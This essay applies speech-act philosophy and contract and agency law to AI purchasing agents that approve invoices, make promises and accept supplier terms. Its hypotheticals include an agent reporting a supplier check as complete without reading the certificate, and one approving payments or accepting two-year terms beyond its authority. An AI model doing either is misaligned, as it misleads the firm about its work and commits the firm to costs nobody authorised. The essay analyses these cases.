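# Which performative acts AI agents should be authorized to perform on behalf of humans

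## What makes an utterance count as a promise, an approval or an acceptance?

A performative act is an act that someone does by saying or recording something. A manager who writes "approved" on an expense claim thereby approves it, and a buyer who writes "we accept" on a quotation accepts it. Neither is reporting an approval or acceptance made elsewhere. Promising, appointing, resigning and declaring a job complete work the same way. People have long performed such acts themselves or through employees, lawyers and clerks. They now also perform them through AI agents, often without any human reading the words before they go out. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through several steps and uses tools that affect the world, such as email or an accounting system.

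Suppose a firm of 40 people uses an AI agent for routine purchasing. In one week of dealing with a supplier, the agent might enter "supplier check complete" in the firm's purchasing system, tell the supplier "You will have our answer by Friday", mark an invoice "approved", and click "I accept" under the supplier's terms of sale. All four utterances are a few words long and look much alike in a log file, but they do different things and go wrong in different ways. The theory that explains why was developed from the 1950s to the 1970s with only human speakers in mind.

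### Describing and doing

Some sentences have the grammar of statements but are used to perform an act. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin collected examples in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), at odds with philosophers' long-held assumption that declarative sentences exist to state facts, truly or falsely. His examples include "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*", said by the person smashing the bottle, "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow", and the line in a will that leaves a watch to a brother. Saying or writing these words in the right circumstances is naming, betting or bequeathing, which is neither true nor false. Lawyers already distinguished the "operative" clauses of a deed, which carry out the transaction, from the "recitals", which set out the background.

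A speaker who says "I promise" without intending to keep the promise has still promised, in bad faith. Austin rejected the view that the real promise happens inside the speaker and the words only report it, because he thought it got the morality of promising backwards. That view would give a good excuse to Hippolytus, who says in Euripides' play that his tongue swore but his heart did not, and also to the bigamist and the man who refuses to pay his bets. So a missing intention does not by itself cancel a promise, whether or not an AI system can have intentions.

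Later philosophers disputed whether "I promise" is also a true statement that the speaker promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Speech Acts* sets out several positions. The philosophers disagree about how saying the words makes a promise, but they take for granted that it does.

No special wording is necessary. Austin looked for a grammatical test for performative acts and found none. "Hereby" is a good sign of one, but an umpire can call a player out by saying only "Out", and a person can accept a bet by saying "Done". "I shall be there" may be a promise, a statement of intention or a forecast, and the hearer often has to judge from the circumstances. "You will have our answer by Friday" is ambiguous in the same way. A firm that forbids its agent to write "I promise" will therefore prevent very few promises, because the agent can still make them in other words.

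### Six conditions, and two ways to fail

Austin then studied how such acts fail, and used those failures to list the conditions an act must meet to succeed. Philosophers now call these felicity conditions.

1. There must be an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, in which certain people say certain words in certain circumstances. A husband who says "I divorce you" where his community recognises no such way of divorcing remains married. The people who withhold acceptance are normally people other than the speaker.
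2. The particular persons and circumstances must be right for the procedure. If a passer-by smashes the bottle and names the ship, the ship has no new name, because nobody had appointed that person to name it. "I appoint you" fails when the speaker has no power to appoint, when someone else already holds the post, or when "you" are a horse.
3. Everyone involved must carry out the procedure correctly. A seller who owns two houses and offers "my house" has left a flaw in the transaction.
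4. They must also carry it out completely. A bet needs a taker. A dignitary who says "I open this library" as the key snaps in the lock has not quite opened it.
5. Where the procedure is meant for people with certain thoughts, feelings or intentions, the participants must have them. Someone who promises should intend to perform, and someone who advises should think the advice good.
6. The participants must afterwards behave as the procedure requires. The promisor keeps the promise.

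If any of the first four conditions fails, the result is a misfire, meaning the act does not take effect and the purported marriage or appointment is void. If the fifth or sixth fails, the result is an abuse, meaning the act takes effect but is defective. The results differ because the first four conditions define the procedure, including which words are used, who says them, in what setting, and how far the procedure must be carried. If one of these is missing, nobody has gone through the procedure, so its conventional effect does not follow. The fifth and sixth concern how people use a procedure that has been completed. A promise that lapsed whenever the promisor was insincere or later changed course would be worthless to the person who received it.

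A void act can still have consequences. A bigamist's second marriage is void, but the bigamist has committed bigamy. Similarly, an invoice approval can be void even though the money has left the account.

Austin acknowledged that the
boundaries between the conditions are not sharp. In his example, one castaway on a desert island tells another to go and pick up wood, and the other replies, "I don't take orders from you." The order may have failed because the speaker was the wrong person to give it, or because the procedure was incomplete, since the castaways had never agreed on a leader. Austin thought the choice between these explanations mattered little in theory, but he offered a useful rule of thumb. The failure falls under the second condition if appointing the speaker beforehand could have prevented it, and is closer to the first if that kind of speaker could never have been appointed.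 An AI agent that approves an invoice above its spending limit resembles the passer-by at the ship, because someone could have raised the limit. If the firm's bank accepts payment orders only from named human beings, the firm can't solve the problem by giving its agent more authority and would have to get the bank to change its procedure.

Several other problems fall outside the six. People may act under duress, by accident or by mistake, and a mistake usually excuses an act without making it void. The hearer normally has to hear the words and take them as a promise, which is why the law has strict rules about serving a writ on the person it names. An act can also meet every condition and still be wrong. If an umpire sincerely but mistakenly calls a batsman out, the call is still valid and the batsman is out.

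By the end of the lectures, Austin had largely given up his initial contrast between performatives and statements, because statements have felicity conditions too. Someone who has not looked into the next room cannot *state* how many people are in it, only guess. Stating is also an act, and it requires the speaker to be in the right position. That left the question of what kinds of act there are.

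### Five classes of act, and the parts of a promise

The philosopher John Searle, a student of Austin's, objected that Austin had classified English verbs when he should have classified acts. *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* classifies acts mainly by their point and by their direction of fit, meaning whether the words have to fit the world or the world has to be made to fit the words. Searle illustrated direction of fit with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. The two lists end up identical, but the detective has to record what the man buys, while the man has to buy what is on his list. The detective can fix a mistake by correcting his list, but a shopper who has brought home pork chops instead of bacon cannot fix his by crossing out "bacon".

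| Class | What the speaker does | Direction of fit | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives (later "assertives") | Commits to something being the case | Words to world | Reporting, concluding |
| Directives | Tries to get the hearer to do something | World to words | Ordering, asking |
| Commissives | Commits to a future course of action | World to words | Promising, pledging |
| Expressives | Expresses a state of mind about something taken as given | None | Thanking, apologising |
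| Declarations | Brings a state of affairs about by declaring it | Both at once | Resigning, dismissing, appointing |

Some acts are both assertions and declarations. An umpire who calls a player out makes a factual claim, which may be wrong, and also settles the matter for the purposes of the game. Searle called these acts representative declarations and argued that institutions need them because an argument over the facts has to end before the next step can begin. A judge or an umpire can lie in performing such an act, unlike someone who declares war.

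Promises got the closest analysis. Searle (1965), in *What is a Speech Act?*, set out conditions that together amount to a promise, assuming that both parties know the language, know what they are doing and are not under threat. The content condition is that the speaker speaks of their own future act. A speaker cannot promise that someone else will do something, but can promise to make sure that they do. The first preparatory condition is that the hearer wants the act done and the speaker believes this; a teacher who "promises" a lazy student a failing grade is warning or threatening the student. The second is that it is not already obvious that the speaker will do the act. The sincerity condition is that the speaker intends to do it. The essential condition is that the speaker intends the words to create an obligation.

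This account covers only honest promises. To include dishonest ones, Searle required only that the speaker take responsibility for intending to do what was promised, whether or not the speaker has that intention. The change brings his account into line with Austin's category of abuse. In *The structure of illocutionary acts* (1969), he allowed more generally that an act can be performed even when a condition that is part of the very notion of that act is not met.

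### Why "approved" works

The essential condition yields a rule that uttering certain words counts as undertaking an obligation, not a rule about what anyone should do. Searle called such rules constitutive, because they create the activity they govern, as the rules of American football create touchdowns. On this view, asking how a promise can create an obligation is like asking how a touchdown can create six points. Rules of etiquette, by contrast, regulate dealings between people that would go on without them.

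Searle later applied the same formula to social life in general. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, he argued that government, property and marriage all have the structure "X counts as Y in context C", and that X keeps this status only as long as people collectively accept it. Unlike a knife, which cuts because of its shape, a twenty-euro note buys things only because people accept it as money. One status can also be the basis for another. Certain noises count as an English sentence, the sentence counts as a promise, and a promise of a certain sort counts as a contract. Philosophers call facts of this kind institutional facts.

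An approval is an institutional fact. When the finance manager of the 40-person firm sets an invoice to "approved", the change in the database (X) counts as an approval (Y) in the context of the firm. If a visitor at an unlocked screen made the same keystrokes, the database would change in the same way, but the invoice would not be approved. The manager's entry counts because people in the firm accept that whoever holds that role can make an invoice payable by saying so. The approval gives the payments clerk a reason to pay that does not depend on what the clerk wants. Searle thought the purpose of institutional facts was to create such reasons.

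Searle thought the acceptance need not be formal. If a group gets into the habit of deciding nothing until Sally arrives, she has a kind of authority that no rule gave her. Austin was more guarded. He held that a procedure can be in general use without being accepted, and that anyone may still reject it. Yet he also granted that new procedures begin when somebody gets away with something, as the first footballer to pick up the ball and run did. Suppose that for six months a firm has paid every invoice its AI agent marked "approved", though no director ever decided it should. On Searle's account, the agent's mark may already have become an approval, but on Austin's, a director who objects in the seventh month can say that there was only ever a habit. It is much safer for the firm to decide beforehand whether the mark counts as an approval.

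Austin and Searle also disagreed about whether a promise needs an institution. Austin sometimes wrote as if every performative act required one. Searle replied that declarations require an institution and a position within it, but that a promise to come and visit requires only the rules of language. If he is right, a firm can prevent an agent from giving valid approvals by withholding the necessary role, but the agent could still inadvertently make a promise in a friendly email. This difference matters less when the promise is supposed to bind the firm, because a company is itself an institutional fact. It is an unusual one because, as Searle pointed out, people create a new entity rather than turn an existing building or group of people into the company. That entity cannot speak for itself, so somebody's words have to count as the company's.

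### Acting for someone else

The conditions so far mostly presuppose that people speak for themselves, but business depends largely on people speaking for others. The second condition allows for this, because a person can be the right one to carry out a procedure when someone else has authorized her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can bequeath only what she owns, unless she has power of attorney, a formal authority to act for the owner.

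Some of the vocabulary comes from the law of agency, which governs such arrangements. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf someone performs an act, here the firm. The third party is the person or system to whom the act is addressed and who may rely on it, here usually the supplier. Ratification is a principal's later adoption of an act done without authority, which makes valid what would otherwise have been a misfire. If a junior buyer accepts a supplier's terms without authority, and the director finds out and adopts the acceptance, the firm is bound as if it had authorised the buyer at the start.

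The word "agent" has different meanings in law and computing. In law, an agent is someone with power to act for a principal and so to change the principal's position towards third parties. In computing, an agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of steps. Such a program may have no power to bind anybody. "AI agent" always has the computing sense, so calling a system an AI agent leaves open whether it has authority to act for anyone.

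### The four acts in the purchasing system

"Supplier check complete" is a representative. It reports that someone or something has carried out the check. If the purchasing system also releases orders as soon as the entry appears, it is a representative declaration, like an umpire's call. The condition most at risk is the fifth, the required thoughts, which for a report means belief on proper grounds. Suppose the agent failed to open the supplier's insurance certificate but wrote "complete" anyway. Following Austin, one could treat the entry as a misfire, because the agent was in no position to state that the check was complete. But the purchasing system releases the order either way, so in practice the entry works as an abuse, which takes effect even though it is hollow. An honest error, such as reading an expired certificate as current, also releases the order, though it breaks none of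 the six conditions.

The message about Friday is a commissive, and the condition it is most likely to fail is the sixth, later conduct. A human buyer who makes a promise on Tuesday will still be around on Friday and will probably remember it, but the agent's task may have ended on Wednesday, leaving nothing running that could send an answer. The message may also fail Searle's content condition. If the answer depends on a decision by the purchasing manager, the agent has tried to promise someone else's future act, and speakers can promise only their own. It could properly have promised to ask the manager and pass on the reply. If the message does count as the firm's promise, silence on Friday is an abuse, because the promise was real and the firm broke it.

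Marking an invoice "approved" is a declaration. It resembles giving permission, which Searle described as removing an existing restriction, because nobody may pay the invoice until someone approves it. The second condition, the right person, is the one most at risk, partly because "approve" is ambiguous. Austin distinguished approving as an exercise of authority from approving as a favourable reaction, and suggested testing whether the act can be done without saying anything. A person can silently approve *of* an invoice, in the sense of finding nothing wrong with it, but cannot silently approve it for payment. An agent instructed to check invoices against orders may write "approved" to mean only that it found nothing wrong, in a field that the payment system treats as authorization to pay. If nobody gave the agent authority to release money, the approval is a misfire, even if the payment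 has gone through.

Clicking "I accept" is a commissive, since it commits the firm to pay and perform on the supplier's terms. It also has the effect of a declaration, because it creates a contract by completing a procedure that the supplier began. The right person is again the condition most at risk, but here the other party is less able to check it. The firm's own staff can look up who may approve invoices, whereas the supplier sees only a click from the firm's account and doesn't know the firm's internal limits on who may accept. The law has its own tests for how far the supplier may rely on appearances. Correct execution is almost as much at risk. Austin left open whether an act between two parties requires both to have the same thing in mind. That question arises in practice when an agent accepts the terms it retrieved on Monday after the supplier has replaced them on Tuesday.

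## Can an AI system perform such an act, or only carry someone else's?

When the purchasing agent clicks "I accept", the supplier sees an acceptance, but it is less clear who has accepted. Perhaps nobody has, and the click only looks like an acceptance. Perhaps the agent has, or perhaps the firm has, using the agent as it might use a letter or a junior buyer. Philosophers have defended all of these answers, mostly for chatbots and for assertion, the act of stating that something is true. Their arguments also apply to approvals, promises and acceptances, though not equally well to each.

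### Is it only an imitation?

The most sceptical answer is that an AI system only imitates speech acts (things people do by speaking) and never performs one. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, illustrate this with ants that happen to trace the words "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand. The ants haven't stated anything, because they don't understand the sentence or intend to say it. If a language model also lacks understanding and intentions, its sentences aren't statements either, however well they fit the conversation.

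Some theories of communication require even more. The philosopher Paul Grice held in 1957 that a speaker who tells a hearer something intends the hearer to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to believe it partly because of that recognition. Such a speaker has to think about other minds. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models cannot do this, because they cannot learn causal relations and an understanding of other minds is a causal theory. The claim about causal relations is doubtful for AI agents, which do more than read text. A purchasing agent, for example, can test cause and effect by changing the quantity in a draft order and seeing what happens to the price.

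Sincerity is another difficulty. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that if a machine simply prints out whatever state it is in, a false output is a breakdown and never a lie, and that assertion, as we understand it, requires a speaker who can decide whether to say what they believe. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, answered with a car navigation system. Suppose a coffee chain pays the engineers to make it misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass the chain's shops. The system is working as its designers intended, yet its directions are insincere in a recognisable sense. But the bad faith seems to belong to the people who arranged the deception.

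One reply to the sceptic is that the missing capacities come in degrees. Williams and Bayne cite experiments in which researchers found patterns in a model's internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. By shifting those patterns, the researchers could make the model treat false statements as true, so the patterns played part of the role that beliefs play. Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters", comparable in some ways to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, would instead change the theory, looking for a more abstract notion of assertion that fits machines as well as people. Williams and Bayne object that nobody has yet worked out such a theory or shown that it is better than the existing ones.

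Neither reply helps the supplier much. Green and Michel (2022) point out in *What Might Machines Mean?* that promising and appointing are not matters of degree. An invoice is either payable or not, and a supplier cannot deliver goods on the basis of a proto-acceptance.

A vending machine is a better answer to the sceptic. It sells a can of lemonade for two euros without understanding or intending anything, and the buyer owns the can. The sceptic can say that the sale is the owner's act, since she stocked the machine and set the price to sell to anyone who paid. That seems right, but it still means that a mindless device can complete a valid act for somebody who doesn't know about the particular transaction. Even when a human speaks, intention is not always necessary. Green and Michel mention the Sunni Muslim practice of "triple talaq", in which a husband who says "talaq" three times in front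 of his wife thereby divorces her, whatever he intends.

For legal acts, the sceptic has a different argument, which doesn't depend on what goes on inside the machine. A court ruling changes someone's legal position because a judge gives it, and the same words from a text generator change nothing. On this argument, AI systems may draft, but only authorized people can perform the binding act. Fluent text does carry no authority of its own, but neither does a new clerk until somebody confers it. Austin's rule of thumb about the castaways implies that the sceptic is right where the rules reserve an office for human beings. In the 40-person firm, however, the directors decide who approves invoices, and the argument doesn't show that they couldn't give that power to an AI system.

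If the sceptic is right about all four of the agent's utterances, each is a misfire until a person adopts it. This is plausible for "supplier check complete", which ought to depend on someone having understood an insurance certificate. The claim is much less plausible for the click on "I accept", which differs from the vending machine's sale mainly because the agent had more options.

### Nobody to hold to it

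*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for a system to be able to assert. First, its outputs must have the function of describing the world. A model trained only to predict text doesn't meet this requirement, but one with further training for correctness may. Second, the people who deal with the system must be able to sanction it for what it says, because assertion is a social practice with norms.

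As Williams and Bayne explain the account, sanctioning has three parts: hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its credibility and it responds, but it would be odd to say that they punish it or that it asserts anything. Butlin and Viebahn think that language models that learn from human feedback are in the same position, because there is little reason to believe that anything is good or bad for them.

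Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, extends the worry about responsibility gaps to promises and orders. These gaps arise when people would normally look for someone to hold responsible but no one fits. The older examples are accidents, such as a lift that learns from traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the lift had learned. Löhr thinks the gap is worse with speech, because speech creates obligations to particular people. If I promise to mow your lawn, I owe it to you, and if I don't, you can complain in a way that a passer-by can't.

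Löhr's main case is an imaginary household assistant that keeps learning from its user. It promises to buy a new product as soon as it comes out, and then doesn't. The manufacturer checks the software, finds no defect and replies, truthfully, that the assistant still has things to learn. The manufacturer never promised to buy the product, and the assistant doesn't seem capable of owing anybody anything. Löhr prefers to widen the notion of responsibility to cover the assistant. The only alternative he sees is to say that the assistant never made a promise, which would leave people with no vocabulary for what it did.

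Widening would not obviously help the supplier. If the answer due on Friday never comes, the supplier may want an explanation, an apology or compensation for a production slot it kept free. An agent whose task ended on Wednesday can offer none of these. The vocabulary is also richer than Löhr suggests. Green and Michel say that a machine designed to convey the information in its sentences "verbally signals" that information, much as a tyre-pressure gauge signals pressure without making a statement. A user can rely on such a signal, and complain about a bad one, without supposing that the machine has made a commitment.

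The dilemma also assumes that nobody else will answer for the AI's words, but Löhr accepts that somebody often does. A customer who orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant and receives socks complains to Amazon, and nobody thinks the assistant owes an apology. The supplier is in much the same position as that customer. It never bought a learning device or agreed to be patient with one, and is dealing with a firm that chose to use an AI agent for purchasing. Courts have so far had little sympathy for companies that disown their chatbots. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a German appeal court rejecting the defence that a medical practice's chatbot was a third party.

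A gap is more likely inside the firm. Suppose the agent tells the purchasing manager, "I'll warn you if their prices change", and never does. Neither the software company nor any colleague made that promise, so the manager has been relying on an assurance that nobody is committed to keeping, just as Löhr describes. She would do better to treat it as a forecast of what the software will do, and to check the prices herself if it matters. How to divide blame is unsettled even when everyone involved is human. *Proxy Responsibility* (2026) notes that philosophers have paid little attention to when principals and the people who act for them are responsible for what they do together.

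### The human speaks through the machine

Nickel suggested that a machine could produce the words while someone else is responsible for them by law or convention. He compared this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour. Although she asks for the flour, the request is her father's. In this literature, a proxy is someone or something that performs a speech act on a principal's behalf.

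Green and Michel's paper in *Minds and Machines* bases a full argument for this view on three ordinary ways in which a speech act can be separated from the moment of speaking.

- In a recorded act, a person writes something down or leaves a voice message. The paper and the recording assert nothing themselves. They preserve what the person asserted.
- In a proxy act, one person speaks for another or for a group. An official who announces that the city council approves the money for a new bus station is not approving it herself. She may have voted against it.
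- In a conditional act, the speaker commits to something if a condition holds. Someone who said in October 2020 that Biden would tackle the pandemic if he won had not yet said that he would tackle it. Once Biden had won, she was committed to that claim without having said another word.

Green and Michel combine the second and third in the example of a tax office. A state that taxes income at 6% is committed to demanding $3,000 from anyone who earns $50,000, even before an official has looked at the file. An official who writes to the taxpayer turns this standing commitment into an actual demand. An official who has authority to write for the state and stays within its existing commitments can do this without Grice's layered intentions about the taxpayer's beliefs. If the official invents an underpayment, the letter contains a lie told on the state's behalf.

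Green and Michel then replace the official with machines. Traffic I is an automatic system that photographs a car doing 100 km/h on an 80 km/h road and sends the driver a letter demanding 50 euros. RobotCop is an imagined patrol robot that stops drivers, asks why they were speeding and decides on anything from a warning to a 20-euro fine. Green and Michel think RobotCop's behaviour would be best explained by attributing beliefs and objectives to it, while Traffic I is too simple for that. An objective is less demanding than an intention because one can have it with little confidence of success, and it need not involve consciousness.

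Green and Michel's 2022 argument has two premises. The first is that some machines signal in words as proxies for a principal, within the limits of what the principal is committed to. The second is that a machine that does this performs a speech act, for which it needs only simple communicative objectives, without the layered intentions Grice described. They concluded that some machines perform speech acts, but claimed this only for machines that were technologically possible, since they knew of none that had been built. An agent that reads certificates, compares offers and writes to suppliers is much closer to RobotCop than to Traffic I.

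The argument as they state it has a flaw. Traffic I fits the description in the second premise, because it signals as the municipality's proxy and within the municipality's commitments, but on their own account it has no objectives. The premise needs to be limited to machines that have objectives. Traffic I's letters can instead be explained by the idea of a conditional act. The municipality has already made it a rule that anyone caught speeding must pay, and the letter notifies a particular driver that the condition has been met. The same explanation works for the vending machine, and would work for a simple script that marks an invoice "approved" whenever the invoice matches its order and is under 500 euros. The firm approved all such invoices when it adopted the rule, and the script only identifies them.

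One of Williams and Bayne's two objections to proxy accounts is that a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious principal. When somebody asks one about the weather, it isn't clear whose statement the answer would be. This objection limits where proxy accounts apply, but it doesn't affect an agent that a firm deploys under the firm's name.

The other objection, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn, is a dilemma. If a proxy is a mere conduit, like someone reading out a script, the account makes a sophisticated agent no different from a talking clock. If it is free to interpret what the principal thinks, it makes its own claims about the principal, and all the doubts about understanding and sanctions apply again. In the purchasing system, the agent is close to a conduit if the manager has read the supplier's terms and told it to accept them, but not when it writes "You will have our answer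 by Friday", because it chose the day itself.

### When the proxy chooses the content

Suppose the manager's only instruction was to order packaging and keep the supplier happy. If nobody at the firm ever thought about Friday, it is hard to see how the manager, or anyone else there, can have promised that date.

Human spokespeople raise the same problem when they answer questions in their own words, within broad guidelines. A politician cannot have intended every sentence his spokesperson improvises at a press conference. Ludwig's solution in *Proxy Assertion* is to credit the principal with the gist and leave the details to the spokesperson. In 2015, for example, a State Department spokeswoman said in an interview that she thought there were "a few stages" to defeating the Islamic State. A journalist could fairly report that the administration had a plan in stages, but not that it had announced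 what she personally thought.

Ludwig concludes that principals can disavow anything that goes beyond the spokesperson's authority, and any detail more specific than they intended to convey, but can also endorse such things afterwards. He suggests that in many contexts, principals endorse a statement by default if they know what the spokesperson said and don't object when they have the chance.

The rule works better for statements than for promises and acceptances. If the firm takes responsibility for the gist of the agent's message, that an answer will come fairly soon, but disowns "Friday", the supplier loses the only part it could plan around. The details of an acceptance are the price, the quantity and the length of the contract, and without them there is hardly anything to accept.

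Ludwig mentions a better model in a footnote, the general power of attorney. Its holder can commit the principal by speaking, even to things the principal never specifically intended. The principal has to intend only to confer the power. This preserves the proxy account, but the promise is now connected to the firm by an earlier decision to let the agent name dates, rather than by a human's thought of Friday. If nobody made that decision, the manager's vague instruction may not be enough.

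### A role instead of a mind

If the grant of authority matters this much, perhaps it is sufficient, whatever the speaker's mind is like. Ludwig's account of human spokespeople largely supports this view. The principal must designate the spokesperson, and the audience must understand the practice of speaking through others and know that this person may speak for this principal. The principal can then be asleep, unconscious or dead when the spokesperson commits him.

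The spokesperson doesn't have to believe the message either. President Nixon's spokesman once denied that a certain decision had ever been put before the president. Even if the spokesman thought this was false, Ludwig says, the charge of lying would apply to Nixon. The spokesman is sincere if he believes he is saying what Nixon wants said.

A group's announcement may not match what any of its members believes. Ludwig describes a chess club that will meet at the library if it is central, the time is convenient and the facilities are adequate. The members vote on each condition separately, and a different third of them rejects each one. Every condition therefore passes by two to one, although no member believes that all three are met. The club can still sincerely announce that the library satisfies its criteria, because its members are jointly committed to acting on that. Lackey (2017), in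 *Group Assertion*, thinks that the group itself is the speaker, which Ludwig denies, but she agrees that a group can assert something when no individual does. A critic who insists on a belief behind every announcement in the firm's name is therefore asking the AI agent for something that human organisations often don't supply.

Ludwig distinguishes two kinds of status that depend on collective acceptance. A chess rook or a 20-dollar bill has a status function, which doesn't require a mind. A judge or a spokesperson has a status role, which only an agent can fill, because filling it means exercising one's agency on purpose. An AI system without intentions could not, strictly speaking, hold such a role, but the firm may not need it to. The firm can decide that an entry the system makes in a particular field counts as the firm's approval. If the people who handle payments accept that, the entry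 has its status in the same way a banknote does.

Green and Michel consider the objection that, on this account, nearly anything could be a proxy. They agree that a proxy needs no minimum level of intelligence, and that almost anything can be deputised to perform an act that depends only on convention. But they argue that some acts, such as warning and asserting, require more. The agent's four utterances divide in roughly the same way. A firm could validly, if unwisely, let a coin toss approve invoices, and a click can complete an acceptance. But authorising an agent cannot make "supplier check complete" true if nobody and nothing has read the certificate. A few other acts, such as apologising, seem to require a state of mind in the person whose act it is, which a role cannot supply either.

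The promise about Friday lies in between. Even if promising needs no office, as Searle thought, the *firm* has promised only if the agent's messages count as the firm's. Ludwig's requirement that the audience know about the arrangement is awkward here, because the supplier has seen no appointment. The wording is little help either. Ludwig notes that a spokesman who said "I" would be talking about himself, since a proxy's words take their meaning from the proxy's own situation. But the supplier's web designer chose the words "I accept" for the button, and they are the same whoever clicks.

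### What the firm has to decide

Someone who thinks the agent is a proxy speaker and someone who thinks its entries merely have a conferred status will disagree about whether it "speaks". But when an invoice is disputed, both will ask whether the firm gave the agent power to release money and whether this invoice was within that power. Neither has to know whether the agent understood the word "approved". Even the sceptic can ask the same questions, because a firm can announce in advance which automated outputs it will treat as its own, and that announcement is an ordinary human act.

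The agent's abilities still affect whether the firm should grant it the power. A system that often misreads certificates is a bad choice for approving suppliers, just as a careless employee would be. If the firm appoints it anyway, its approvals are valid, even though some will be wrong.

The grant also has to be fairly specific. A manager who writes each message herself uses her own judgement to limit what the firm promises, but when an agent chooses the words, nobody may have considered the particular promise. The grant therefore has to state which acts the agent may perform, up to what amount, and with which suppliers. If the agent tells a supplier to expect an answer by Friday, an instruction to "handle purchasing" leaves it unclear whether the firm has promised one. Ludwig observes that such vagueness is useful to principals, who can decide afterwards which of their spokesperson's words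 to stand behind. It is much less useful to the supplier, who has to decide before Friday whether to keep the production slot free.

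## When is a person bound by terms an AI agent accepts?

Suppose the purchasing manager tells the agent to buy one month of a delivery-tracking service for the Christmas rush. The agent finds a supplier and clicks "I accept" on its checkout page. The terms set a minimum period of two years at €200 a month, so the supplier now expects €4,800 instead of the €200 the manager expected to spend. After the two years, the contract renews every year unless the customer cancels in time.

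Whether the firm owes the larger sum depends on whether the click counts as the firm's acceptance. Lawyers have two ways of attributing the click to the firm. On the tool route, the AI agent is equipment, like a fax machine, and its output is the firm's act. On the agency route, the AI agent is more like a junior buyer, whose power to commit the firm comes from the firm and has limits.

### Offer and acceptance

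An offer is a proposal of definite terms by someone willing to be held to them, and an acceptance is agreement to those same terms. A reply that changes the terms is a new offer. In online shops, the customer's order is often the offer, and the seller accepts by confirming it. Whether the order is an offer or an acceptance, the customer has agreed to the terms on the page.

Common-law courts generally don't require both parties to have the same thing in mind, a question that Austin left open. A judge asks what a reasonable person in the seller's position would have taken the buyer's words and conduct to mean, so a buyer who signs a contract without reading it has still agreed to it. The main exception is a mistake that the other side knew about. If a seller types €10 as the price of a machine worth €10,000, a buyer who realises the mistake can't hold the seller to that price.

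On this approach, what the AI agent understood by "I accept" hardly matters, but the page's appearance may. American courts generally hold customers to click-through terms if the page gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the customer did something that clearly showed agreement. Judges developed that test for human readers. Pale grey print at the foot of a page may not count as notice to a person, but software that reads the page's underlying text finds it as easily as the headline. A firm that pleads lack of notice would be asking the court to judge the page by how it would look to a human, even though no human read it.

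### The tool route

The firm's most obvious defence is that no human there agreed to two years. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute adopted by nearly every American state, addresses that argument. Section 14 covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under the Massachusetts legislature's version, *Section 14*, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A program and a person can also form one.

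UETA's commentary explains that the intention a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine. It also foresaw software that would learn and act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if such software arrived.

Section 14 helps the supplier only by removing one objection. It leaves the rest of contract law in place, including the rules on what the terms are, and doesn't settle whose electronic agent a program is. Under a separate section of UETA, an electronic record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters gave the example of a company's computer that orders goods when stock figures meet set parameters. That case is easy because the computer stays within its parameters, unlike an agent that buys two years instead of one month.

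The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which covers interstate and foreign commerce, also doesn't define when a program's action is legally attributable to a person. Under the Act, a contract can't be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

An attribution rule determines whose act an automated system's output counts as. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission that drafts commercial laws for states to adopt, includes one in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. Under article 5, which is similar to section 14, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing automated acts. Otherwise, the act is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

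The guide published with the Model Law explains that this means the person with the strongest link to the act, judged objectively. Relevant facts include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An act can be attributed to the user even if they did not know about the particular step or the outcome was unexpected. The drafters considered a rule for determining what a user intended or knew when the system acted alone, perhaps from the system's design and the circumstances in which it was deployed. They left the matter to judges instead, partly because national laws on intention vary so much.

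Article 8 gives the user some protection against surprises, but it is optional. Where a state includes it, the other party cannot rely on an automated act if two conditions hold, unless the parties have agreed otherwise:

1. The user could not reasonably have expected the act.
2. The other party knew, or ought to have known, that the user did not expect it.

The guide's starting point is that a business using an automated system bears the risk of its output. Article 8 makes an exception where the other side would be taking advantage. Some people involved in the drafting thought ordinary contract law already had adequate remedies, such as the rules on mistake, and that a special provision might interfere with them.

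The UN General Assembly recommended the Model Law to all states in December 2024. A model law has no force until a state enacts it, and the guide lists no state that has. More than 90 states had enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, so the new one may spread too. Until then, article 7 is mainly useful as a statement of what the tool route implies and as a clause that companies can copy into their contracts.

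### The agency route

The same problem arises with a human agent, such as a junior buyer who is told to buy one month but signs for two years. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out the rules for such cases in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). It summarizes judge-made law and is not a statute, but American courts often follow it.

An agent has actual authority when the principal has granted it the power to bind them. This authority includes whatever the agent reasonably understands the principal to want. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant who learns at three in the afternoon that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. The employer never mentioned couriers or prices,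 but the job was urgent and the choice was sensible, so the assistant probably had authority to make it.

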